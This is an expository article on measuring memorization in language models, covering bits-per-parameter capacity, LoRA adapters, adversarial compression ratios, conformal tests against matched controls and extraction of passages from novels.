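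Memorization in a network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,600 strings. The network can therefore store all of 10,000 strings, which contain 7 million bits. With 100,000 strings, it can store an average of about 250 of each string's 704 bits. If it spread those bits evenly across strings and tokens, it would give the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 135, compared with 1 in 2,048 for a random guess. It would then hold about a third of the information in every string but probably be unable to reproduce any of them in full.

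The capacity is well below the space the parameters occupy. Networks with 16-bit parameters stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter. With 32-bit parameters the average rose to 3.83, so doubling the space added only 9%. When Morris and colleagues changed the length of the random strings or the size of the vocabulary, the capacity figure predicted the stored total to within about 2% on average.

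### Why random strings give a guarantee

A network that has never trained on a particular random string can still encode it in fewer than 704 bits by luck, but the probability of saving at least *t* bits is at most 2 to the power −*t*. A saving of several hundred bits is therefore almost conclusive evidence that the network has stored information about the string.

The measured total is also a lower bound. The entropy of the strings, H(X), is known exactly because the experimenters chose the source. The network's code length is, on average, at least H(X | M), the uncertainty that remains given the model, so subtracting it from H(X) gives at most I(X; M), apart from the bit per string that the max rule leaves out. A second reason the measured capacity is a lower bound is that better training might store more.

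On real text, the first term is also an estimate. Suppose the ideal code for a sentence, given full knowledge of English, takes 40 bits, and the reference model's code takes 60. Up to 20 bits of ordinary English can then be counted as memorized. Errors in the trained model's code length make the memorization estimate too low instead. The estimate is therefore a difference between two upper bounds, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound on memorization.

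### Other capacity figures

Several other groups have measured capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented biographies, and Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used bare random facts. Song and Ye, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used random labels. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, returned to random strings but trained only an adapter, a small addition to a finished network.

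| Measured by | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, training all parameters | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, training a LoRA adapter | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | About 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts of three tokens | 2.04 to 2.19 |
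| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

Training time accounts for some of the spread. Tan and colleagues found that one 2.2-million-parameter network held 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and was still gaining a few percent with each doubling of training steps. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and held about half as much after 100 exposures.

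The experimenters also count different things. Each invented person has attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer, which total 47.6 bits without the name. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the tokens that state these facts, not the sentences around them, although a network needs some of its parameters to handle those sentences. The measured capacity was slightly lower when each person had a single fixed biography instead of many rewordings, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to networks wasting space on sentence structure.

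Uncounted sentences cannot be the whole explanation, because Basareh and colleagues used none and still measured about 2 bits. Their networks received a subject and a relation, such as "Paris" and "capital of", and had to produce the object, though the facts actually used were random. They looked for the smallest network that gave every object correctly, so storing only part of the set did not count. This standard is stricter than taking the highest total on any dataset, which may be part of the reason for the result. Another possible reason is that only the object counts toward the total, although the network also has to tell thousands of subjects and relations apart. In a random string, every token counts, including those that serve as cues for later ones. None of these experiments isolates that effect.

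Basareh and colleagues also report that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the network. This is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter because the embedding table, which holds a row of parameters for every token in the vocabulary, grows with the data. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. A network of width 19 memorized it with only 4,617 parameters outside the table. But the table had a row for every entity and every relation, which added about 316,000 parameters. Including these brings the ratio down to 2.18 bits per parameter.

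Their criticism of earlier work is stronger. If the batch size and number of steps are fixed, a network trains on each example less often as the dataset grows, so experimenters may conclude that the network has reached its capacity when it only needs more training. Tuning can also change the result. In some datasets, every relation was symmetric, so one fact implied another. Networks could use this symmetry to store the facts with a smaller width, but only after an extensive search over training settings. When Basareh and colleagues tuned just the learning rate and batch size, the symmetric facts required the same width as unrelated ones. Whether a network stores two facts or one fact and a rule can therefore depend on how well its training is tuned.

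The lowest figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from an experiment designed to calibrate a study of grokking. Song and Ye trained networks of roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters to map four random tokens to a random label. Only the label counts, at about 6.8 bits. Training also worked against storage, because dropout switched off a random part of the network at each step and strong weight decay kept pulling the parameters towards zero. The score also subtracts bits when a network is confidently wrong. The figure is what this training procedure achieved on a few dataset sizes, and it does not establish a limit for small transformers.

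Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of trained networks to 8 bits each and lost almost none of the networks' capacity to store facts. Rounding to 4 bits cut that capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, even though 4 bits are in principle more than enough to hold 2.

### Adapters

People often fine-tune a large model by training a small adapter while keeping the model's original weights fixed. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. The inner dimension these two matrices share is called the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 32,000 parameters instead of a million. People publish these adapters separately from the model, so it matters how much private data one could contain.

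Tan and colleagues found that how much a model can memorize depends on more than its number of parameters. On their small network, an adapter of rank 16 stored 3.40 bits per parameter and one of rank 1 stored 2.39. Storage also depended on which layers the adapters were in. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and layers that process each position separately. Adapters of nearly equal size stored 2.03 bits per parameter in the attention layers and 3.06 in the others.

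The scale of the fixed network's outputs can also lower the adapter's measured capacity. Attached to an untrained network, the rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. That network's output scale was so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues let training adjust one additional number, which multiplied the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter. This was more than it stored on a pretrained network, so the adapter does not seem to need the patterns learned in pretraining.

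*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that lower ranks can store more knowledge per parameter, apparently the opposite result. The amount of data may explain the difference. If the dataset stays the same while the adapter grows, a large adapter has room left over and stores less per parameter. Tan and colleagues tried datasets larger than each adapter could hold. They also checked their estimate on 1,024 unseen strings, where it never exceeded a quarter of a bit per string.

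The estimate can also be much too low. A pretrained network is fitted to ordinary text, so it initially needs far more than 704 bits to encode a random string, 1,165 on average in one case. An adapter that reduces this to 710 bits still scores zero because the total remains above 704. Some of that reduction comes from adapting to random tokens in general, but some may be specific to the string.

A network can also store nearly all the bits of a text and still fail to recite it. Suppose it gives probability 1 to the correct token at 63 of the 64 positions in a random string, and has no information about the other token. It has stored 693 of the 704 bits, but if it always picks the most probable token, it will almost certainly get that one wrong. A probability above one half for every correct token would guarantee exact recall. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found this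 pattern in real adapters. Recall failed even though the average loss was close to zero, and a few positions that remained hard to predict caused many of the failures. The paper also fits a power law for how much an adapter reduces the loss as its rank and the length of the text change, but this law gives the average reduction per token, not the adapter's total capacity.

How much of its capacity an adapter uses depends on the kind of training. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits, in the data for a task that did not otherwise require storing anything. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers stored an average of 4.5 bits of each identifier that appeared once in the training set, and 23.8 bits of each that appeared 16 times. A model that has stored 4.5 bits of an identifier still has only about a 1 in 4 million chance of producing it correctly.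 Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for good answers it generated itself, stored nothing because the model never generated a planted identifier.

Three-digit addition has no planted secret that gives an exact count, so Tan and colleagues compared the bits saved on 2,000 training answers with the bits saved on 2,000 unseen ones. The difference equals regret minus EDL, apart from any difference in difficulty between the two sets, which they removed using adapters trained on neither. Fine-tuning on answers stored about 193 bits specific to the training set, while reinforcement learning stored about 57 at nearly the same accuracy. Both used a tiny fraction of the capacity of the adapter, which had 2.2 million parameters.

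### Memorization of real text

Large language models have the opposite problem, because they train on far more text than they could store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. Spread over a trillion training tokens, that is 0.025 bits per token. The average is no comfort to any one person, though, since 25 billion bits would be enough for about 760 million ten-digit phone numbers. (The calculation also assumes that a figure measured on networks of at most 20 million parameters still applies to one several hundred times larger.)

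To see how networks divide their capacity when there is something to learn, Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with FineWeb, a large, already deduplicated collection of web pages. They cut the text into sequences of 64 tokens and removed duplicates again, because cutting had made 1% to 2% of the sequences identical. Then they trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and estimated unintended memorization with two kinds of reference model. One had the same number of parameters as the tested network but was trained on much more text. The other, called the oracle, was a larger model trained on the full range of data.

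Memorization measured against the oracle first rose with dataset size, as the network recorded more sequences. It fell beyond a certain size, where the network was learning patterns that helped with all the text but encoded its training sequences less well than the oracle did.

That fall does not necessarily mean that the network held fewer bits about its training sequences. Suppose a small network would need 260 bits to encode a sequence it had never seen and needs 210 after training on it, while the oracle needs 200. Training on the sequence saved 50 bits, but the estimate is zero because the oracle's code is shorter. With a reference model of the same size, which also needs 260 bits, the estimate would be 50. The oracle is a sensible reference for measuring what the network reveals beyond the best general knowledge of English. A reference of equal size is more informative about what the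 network has retained, and the choice between them can decide whether a single text counts as memorized.

Extraction followed a similar pattern. Morris and colleagues gave each network the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it produced the rest. Networks trained on very small datasets completed every training sequence. As the dataset grew, the rate fell but stayed above zero, approaching the rate for unseen sequences, which a network can complete only because they are predictable. So on large deduplicated datasets, successful extraction reflected generalization on average.

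The two averages agreed, but the experiment still found exceptions. Sequences with many rare words were memorized the most, as the earlier example of the single Dutch letter would suggest. The converging rates don't show how repeated text affects memorization, because the experimenters had removed it. They also derived a law from the same networks that uses capacity and dataset size to predict how well membership inference works.

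### Does a network generalize only when it is full?

As the datasets grew, the loss on unseen text rose and then fell, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues found that the loss began to fall when the information in the dataset exceeded the network's capacity. They suggest that a network which can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing is generalization. The turning point moved with the size of the network, so more data alone does not explain the improvement.

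The abstract of the 2025 version describes this point as the start of grokking. The abstract of the version published in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, omits the word "grokking" but still describes models as memorizing "until their capacity fills" and then beginning to generalize.

A network can generalize without first memorizing its training labels even when it has room for all of them, so lack of space does not always explain generalization. Song and Ye show this with small transformers that learn division modulo a prime number. For the prime 107, they trained on half of all possible equations, whose labels contain about 38,400 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network of about 49,000 parameters could store these labels. Yet a network with about 137,000 parameters, nearly three times as many, generalized without any delay in at least one of ten runs.

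Song and Ye explain this by comparing how quickly a network memorizes with how quickly it generalizes, measuring each separately. The memorization time is the number of passes through the data a network needs to fit random labels with the same information content as the real ones. The generalization time is the number of passes it needs to reach 99% accuracy on equations outside the training set. If the generalization time is shorter, the network finds the rule before it has time to store the labels, regardless of its capacity.

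Memorization time depends mainly on the fraction *f* of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. Over the range they tested, it was about

12 × e^(11.1*f*)

passes. A network whose capacity the labels would half fill needs about 3,100 passes to memorize them. If they would fill only a tenth of it, 37 passes are enough. Generalization also speeds up in larger networks, but less steeply, so from a certain size onwards memorization is faster. Those larger networks grok. They fit their training equations first and find the rule later, with even more unused space than the networks that generalized at once.

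The size at which the two times cross was a good guide to the size at which grokking began. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking consistently began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. The offset changed with the training settings, and ten primes is a small sample. The number of equations grows with the square of the prime, which slows memorization. When extrapolated, the fitted formulas imply that no size of network should grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions across the primes 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

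Limited capacity still matters for the smallest networks. For several primes, the smallest networks that learned the task had slightly too few parameters to store the labels, so they could hardly have succeeded without finding a rule shorter than the list of labels. Morris and colleagues describe this situation. They also trained their networks for a million steps, which gave any network with enough capacity time to memorize the data. This may be why capacity appeared to be decisive.

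Modular division has a single rule, which a network has either learned or not. Text has many patterns, and a network learns some within minutes and others only after billions of tokens, so there is no single generalization time to compare with the time it takes to memorize. For example, a network could learn the grammar of a letter long before it memorizes the phone number at the bottom, and memorize that number long before it learns some rarer rule that the letter also follows.

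## How can one tell whether a particular text is memorized or merely predictable?

If a model has room for 760 million phone numbers, we can't tell from this capacity alone whether it has memorized a particular one. Morris and colleagues' estimate of memorization for a single text depends on which reference model they choose.

### One passage and four reference models

Suppose a model needs 40 bits to encode a 50-token passage from its training data. The figures in this table are invented, but real ones would probably fall in the same order.

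| Reference model | Bits it needs | Estimated memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, never trained on the passage | 190 | 150 bits |
| Same size and same data, minus the passage | 160 | 120 bits |
| Larger, never trained on the passage | 120 | 80 bits |
| Larger, trained on the passage | 30 | 0 bits |

The smaller reference model predicts English less well than the tested model, so the estimate counts 30 bits of the tested model's general skill at English as memorization. The larger reference model can predict parts of the passage that a model of the tested size could only have memorized, which lowers the estimate by 40 bits. In the last row, the reference model has also memorized the passage, so the subtraction removes the memorized information that the two models share.

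That last case is a practical risk because large models train on overlapping collections of web pages, so any capable reference model has probably trained on famous texts. Even the reference models that Morris and colleagues used for real text had trained on the tested sequences, as part of a much larger dataset. This probably had little effect, because they had removed duplicates and each sequence was a tiny share of the dataset. But if a speech appears on thousands of web pages, a reference model trained on those pages could hide nearly all of the memorization.

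The right way to measure how training on a passage changed a model is to compare that model with another of the same size, trained on the same data except for the passage.

### Training without the text

Counterfactual memorization makes this comparison directly. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues defined it for language models in 2023, and Vitaly Feldman and Zhang had earlier estimated the same kind of difference for image classifiers. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, write the definition for a text *y* as

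mem(*y*) = E[S(A(D), *y*)] − E[S(A(D′), *y*)].

Here A is the training algorithm, D is a random selection of the available data that includes *y*, and D′ is one that excludes *y*. S measures how well the resulting model does on *y*, and E is the average over selections and the randomness of training. If S is log₂ of the probability the model assigns to *y*, the result is in bits. In the example, it is (−40) − (−160) = 120 bits. Morris and colleagues treat this as a special case of their definition, in which the reference is another model of the same family.

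The same set of models can be used to test every text. If 200 models each train on a random half of the data, any given text will be in the training data of about 100 of them and absent from the rest. But this still takes 200 training runs, and Schwarzschild and colleagues call the method impractical for legal use. It also measures what the training procedure does on average, whereas a complaint about a deployed chatbot concerns one finished model.

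Counterfactual memorization can miss text that appears in many documents. Thousands of web pages carry the Gettysburg Address, so a model trained without one of those pages can reproduce the speech just as well. The page's counterfactual memorization is therefore about zero, even though the model has memorized the speech. Measuring memorization of the speech requires removing every copy, which means deciding what counts as a copy. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when their exact-match filter left near-copies of the deleted passages in the training data.

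### The shortest prompt that works

Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a measure that needs only the finished model. The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of a text *y* is

ACR = |*y*| / |*x**|,

where |*y*| is the length of the text in tokens and *x** is the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly *y* when it always picks the most probable next token. They count a text as memorized if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set to 1. Their reasoning is that a prompt shorter than the text cannot spell the text out, so the model must supply the rest from its parameters. The prompt can be gibberish. A developer can easily instruct a chatbot not to continue a famous passage, which defeats a completion test, but a search over all prompts is harder to evade. (Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore also tried it on models after unlearning.)

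The search is approximate because testing every prompt is infeasible. It starts with five random tokens. An optimizer called GCG uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries a batch of them, and keeps the prompt that makes the target text most probable. It repeats this up to 200 times. If the prompt then produces the text, the search restarts with one token fewer; otherwise, it restarts with five more tokens and more rounds of optimization. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true one. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the search took between a few minutes and about ten hours per text on a single graphics processor.

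On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with published training data, 47 of 100 famous quotations had a ratio above 1, and the average for the quotations was 1.17. No sentence from Associated Press articles published after the model's training had a ratio above 1, and neither did any of 100 strings of random tokens. Some ordinary Wikipedia sentences from the training data did, and the average for the Wikipedia sentences fell between those for the quotations and the news sentences. Larger Pythia models compressed more of the quotations.

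The random strings are weaker evidence than they seem. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as nine-token prompts. Each prompt leads to only one output, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself. A check of 100 random strings would therefore almost certainly find none, whatever the model has stored.

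The news sentences are a better check, but two other results suggest that predictable text can pass the ACR test. When Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the 100 quotations, the average ratio fell to 0.68, which they take to suggest that ACR measures memory of exact wording. However, 11% of the paraphrases still had a ratio above 1, and these are false positives unless they kept long stretches of the original. The Wikipedia sentence they give as an example of memorization, "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana", also follows a template shared by many articles about old buildings.

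This can happen because the ratio counts tokens instead of bits. A freely chosen token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry 15.6 bits, while a token of ordinary prose often takes only a few bits to encode. A ten-token prompt can therefore carry up to 156 bits, while the model might need only 50 bits to encode a twelve-token sentence it never trained on. So a prompt can have fewer tokens than the text, giving a ratio above 1, and still contain more information. Schwarzschild and colleagues count tokens because that is easier to explain to people without technical training. They also discuss thresholds that vary with the text, such as the ratio achieved by SMAZ, a compressor for short strings. Far fewer texts pass that test. Alternatively, they suggest using the text's code length under a language model known not to have trained on it, which again requires a reference model.

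### A quotation from after the cutoff

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the ACR search on Llama 2 13B with two sports quotations. The first, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, has 17 tokens, and the search found a 14-token prompt that produced it, for a ratio of 1.21. The second, by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, has 23 tokens, and the search found a 22-token prompt, for a ratio of 1.05. Both ratios exceed 1, so the ACR criterion classifies both quotations as memorized, even though Brunson said his during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after Llama 2's training ended.

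The demonstration has limits. In 11 of Cooper and colleagues' 16 runs, the published code accepted prompts that failed when the model generated text. They therefore changed the criterion to accept a prompt if the target's tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9. Over 23 tokens, that guarantees only about a 9% chance of producing the whole sentence, whereas the definition of ACR requires an exact match. The Brunson prompt also contained several words of the quotation, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario". Cooper and colleagues suggest a penalty for such overlap, which could push Brunson's ratio below 1 and would leave Gretzky's unchanged.

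One quotation that passes by a single token is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it does show that a ratio above 1 does not prove memorization, at least under the relaxed criterion. To tell whether a model has memorized a famous quotation, one needs to know how the same model handles quotations it cannot have memorized. The original checks did not show this, because Schwarzschild and colleagues tested unseen text only on Pythia models, and news sentences are not much like aphorisms.

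### Matched controls

Cooper and colleagues build their alternative on that comparison. In one extreme case, they asked a version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, to repeat passages word for word. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer passages. The rates are nearly equal because the model was copying from the prompt, so the first rate alone is not evidence of memorization. Comparing the two rates reveals the copying without any special rule against such prompts.

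To turn the comparison into a decision about one text, the candidate, they use a conformal test, a standard statistical method based on ranks:

1. Fix the model, the prompts, the scoring rule and the acceptable false-positive rate α before looking at any scores.
2. Collect N matched controls. They should resemble the candidate in source, format and length, but the model must not have trained on them or on near-copies of them.
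3. Score each control, for example by the probability the model gives to its ending after reading its opening.
4. Score the candidate in the same way, and calculate *p* = (1 + C) / (N + 1), where C is the number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate.
5. Claim memorization if *p* is at most α. Otherwise, make no claim.

If the model never trained on the candidate and the controls are well matched, the candidate is just another text of the same kind, equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 texts. To pass the test with 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, it must score higher than the fifth-best control, which has a probability of at most 5/5,001. This bound holds however the scores are distributed, but the number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 controls, the smallest possible *p* is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%.

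The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of controls. For 95% of possible sets of 5,000, the true false-positive rate at this threshold is between about 0.03% and 0.2%. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 5,000 passages that the model has never trained on should expect about five false claims. To keep the chance of any false claim across all 5,000 tests at 0.1%, the simplest correction would require about five million controls.

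A candidate that fails the test may still be memorized, because the model could store only part of it or store it in a form that this prompt does not elicit.

### Ten tokens and fifty tokens of Wikipedia

For a test on real text, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, all in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it generate the next 10 or 50.

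| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Lowest probability that counts as memorized, at α = 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| The same threshold as a code length | 0.07 bits | 16.8 bits |
| Training passages above it, minus false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The model completes short endings of text it has never trained on about a quarter as often as those of training text, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization is prediction. Single-token endings would be almost useless for this comparison, because the model completed 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls. For 50-token endings, the completion rate on controls is close to zero, and what remains comes from one control that turned out to contain text from before 2024.

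As endings get longer, the probabilities in the lower half of the table reveal more memorization, while the rate of exact completion falls by a factor of ten. Many 10-token endings are so easy to guess that the model must be nearly certain of one before its probability counts as evidence of memorization. But the model almost never gives a fresh 50-token ending a probability of even 1 in 100,000, so a training passage that reaches this level stands out, even though the model would rarely generate it.

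A few controls can strongly affect the result. A detailed check found older text in 12 of the 5,000 controls, and ten of those had the highest scores. Such contamination makes the test too cautious. Removing the 12 controls raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest possible level.

Poor matching can have the opposite effect. An entry from 2022 may describe people and events also covered by newspapers in the model's training data, while an entry from 2024 may describe events absent from that data. The older entry is then more predictable even if the model has stored none of its sentences. Liu and colleagues note earlier findings that such differences had distorted the standard tests of membership inference. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that if the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the true rate of false claims can exceed the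 certified one. Training on news coverage alone seems unlikely to make a model reproduce 50 tokens of an entry exactly, but it could help a passage pass a threshold of 17 bits.

### Four novels and memoirs, window by window

Cooper and colleagues score the whole of each book, because a single book has no population to sample. They move a 100-token window through the text in small steps and record the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to the second half of each window given the first. They pair each book from the training data with a control book by the same author, published after the training cutoff. The threshold is the highest score in the control book, rounded up to a power of ten.

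| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Code length | Share of book above threshold | Share at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 70 bits | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 90 bits | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 80 bits | 31.3% | 28.4% |
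| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | 80 bits | Almost none | Almost none |

A probability of 10⁻²¹ seems far too small to be evidence of anything. As a code length it is 70 bits for 50 tokens, or 1.4 bits per token, and no passage of the control's own prose was easier for the model than that. Even the lowest threshold, 10⁻²⁷, comes to only 1.8 bits per token. Fifty random tokens from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 would take about 850 bits. (The model chose only among its 40 most probable tokens at each step, so its full distribution would give slightly longer codes.)

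The *Killer Instinct* row is the most reassuring because it shows that the method does not report memorization for every book in the training data. The model trained on this book, yet only one of its windows scored above the threshold, and its scores were otherwise indistinguishable from those of the control.

These thresholds have no certified false-positive rate. The thousands of windows are not independent controls, because they overlap and share an author, a plot and a style. A longer control book would also be more likely to contain one very predictable passage. The threshold also depends on what Cooper and colleagues removed. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has almost certainly memorized, and leaving the poem in would have made the threshold much higher. They checked each removed passage by hand, but they removed such quotations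 only from the controls, so any old quotations in the training books still count towards the shares in the table. The last column is therefore a useful check. It shows that more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* still passes a threshold about 17 bits stricter.

### Memorized but out of reach

A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ is not going to appear in a chat window. If each attempt produces the passage with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* attempts. When *p* is 10⁻²¹, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

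Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that clears the threshold and that someone could also obtain in a realistic number of attempts. Their example is 100,000 attempts, which requires a probability of at least about 3 in 100,000, or a code length of at most 15 bits. By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, and 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. Another 56% of the book clears the threshold and so counts as memorized, but is not extractable by sampling.

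Where that line falls depends on the extraction method as well as the model. A beam search, which follows many promising continuations at once, took about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts and recovered 10.4% of the book word for word. That included 1.8% of the book that random sampling would not have reached in 100,000 attempts.

### Other models or other texts

Counterfactual memorization compares many models on one text, while a conformal test compares many texts on one model. The conformal test takes far less compute, since scoring 5,000 more passages takes minutes and training 5,000 more models is infeasible. The number of models also limits membership inference with reference models. With 256 of them, one cannot establish a false-positive rate below about 0.4% from ranks alone, so the best-known attack of this kind fits a bell curve to the scores and extrapolates.

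Controls show how predictable similar texts are, not how predictable this one is. Suppose the threshold is 17 bits. A standard legal disclaimer might take 10 bits under a model that has never trained on it, so it would pass the test and be counted as memorized. An eccentric diary entry might take 250 bits before training and 100 afterwards. It would fail, even though the model has stored 150 bits about it. The rate of false claims can still be correct across all texts of the kind, because the controls will include a similar share of disclaimers. But when a single passage passes, one still needs to check whether it is unusually predictable for its kind.

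Phone numbers largely avoid this difficulty because anyone can make good controls for them, which isn't possible for a paragraph of the woman's prose. A tester can take a sentence that leads up to her number, keep the area code, and replace the remaining digits at random to make 999 other numbers. If the model gives the real number a higher probability than all of them, *p* is 1/1,000. This test requires no reference model or retraining.

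### Is high-entropy text harder to memorize?

Researchers often report that less predictable (higher-entropy) text is harder to memorize. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment on 10,000 sentences in which models were less certain of each next token in sentences they had not memorized. For memorized and half-memorized sentences, the entropy of the models' predictions dropped at around the 32nd token.

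But this is the entropy of the trained model's own next-word predictions, and memorizing a sentence lowers it. The correlation would therefore appear even if all sentences were equally hard to memorize.

Random strings avoid this circularity because the experimenter sets their entropy in advance. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) trained each model repeatedly on one random string, drawn from an alphabet of 2 to 26 letters. At first the models learned only which letters occur, and they did better on low-entropy strings because a guess between two letters is right half the time. Once they began to memorize, their accuracy rose faster on high-entropy strings and eventually exceeded their accuracy on low-entropy ones.

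The difference is larger in bits than in accuracy. A string of 1,024 letters holds 1,024 bits if its alphabet has two equally likely letters and about 4,800 if it has 26. A model that recites both strings has stored almost five times as much information about the second. One possible reason for the faster learning is that short stretches of a varied string are nearly unique. The preceding two or three letters are usually enough to identify a position in the string with the 26-letter alphabet, compared with about ten for the two-letter alphabet.

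Whether high-entropy text is harder to memorize depends on whether one counts completed passages or saved bits. A model needs more stored bits to recite high-entropy text, so with a fixed number of bits per text it will complete fewer such passages. But high-entropy text also contains more information to store, which fits the finding by Morris and colleagues that sequences with many rare words were the most memorized. A completion test will therefore mostly find licence notices and slogans, while a count of saved bits gives more weight to serial numbers and names, even where the model cannot recite them in full.

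### Is extraction evidence of memorization?

Morris and colleagues argue that generating a text "does not necessarily serve as a proof of memorization", and they attribute all successful extraction on their large deduplicated datasets to generalization. Liu and colleagues found that models could still complete some passages that had been deleted from the training data, which seems to support this view.

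Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-duplicates of training data from the sequences it treated as unseen. If a model has trained on a slightly different copy of a passage, completing the passage still counts as memorization. They add that the failure of one extraction procedure is not evidence against another that has a properly calibrated threshold.

The first objection is partly right, but Liu and colleagues largely agree with it. They describe many of the surviving completions as de facto members of the training set, and they conclude that completion and membership overlap heavily. They mainly object to defining membership by shared runs of tokens.

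The objection is stronger against Morris and colleagues' claim that generalization explains *all* the successes. Removing exact duplicates can leave near-duplicates shared between the training and unseen sequences, which raises the completion rate for "unseen" text. But their experiment is also a matched comparison, and in one respect it is better than the Wikipedia test, because the training and unseen sequences came from the same collection and period. It found no average difference between them for small networks and text without repeats. Cooper and colleagues found large differences for a model with 70 billion parameters and a bestseller widely quoted on the web, and almost none for *Killer Instinct*. These results are compatible, because the size of the difference depends on the model, the text and how often the text is repeated. Extraction is good evidence of memorization where the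 completion rate or probability clearly exceeds that of matched controls.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets that shared no run of *n* tokens with a chosen target text, for example by using many shorter, overlapping fragments of it. The models then completed the target word for word, and the method worked for all six texts the researchers wanted to plant. Such a text could score far above any matched control, although neither the text nor a near-copy of it was in the training data. A high score is therefore not proof that a model was trained on the text, but it still shows that information about that particular text reached the model. Only someone who already had the whole text could have cut it into those fragments.

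## Does good generalization require storing examples, and are they stored separately?

Matched controls can show that a model holds information about a particular text, but not whether it needed that information to predict other texts well. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that for some kinds of data, no training method can avoid memorization without losing accuracy. If a model doesn't need the memorized information to predict other texts well, memorization wastes capacity, and better training could avoid it.

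### One photograph of a kakapo

Suppose a network trains on 10,000 labelled photographs, and only one shows a kakapo, a flightless green parrot that looks little like the other birds in the set. If nothing else in the data indicates that such an animal is a bird, the network can label this photograph correctly only by storing its label. The stored label will help with one new photograph in 10,000 if kakapos appear that often, but it is practically useless if they appear in only one in ten million. A single training photograph isn't enough to determine which is the case.

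Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 rare subtypes each make up one photograph in 10,000, and a million much rarer ones each make up one in ten million. On average, about 370 subtypes from the first group and 1,000 from the second will appear exactly once in the training set. A learner that stores none of these 1,370 labels will mislabel about 3.7% of new photographs that it could have got right, nearly all of them from the 370 more common subtypes. To avoid these errors, it has to store all 1,370 labels, because it can't distinguish the useful ones from the rest.

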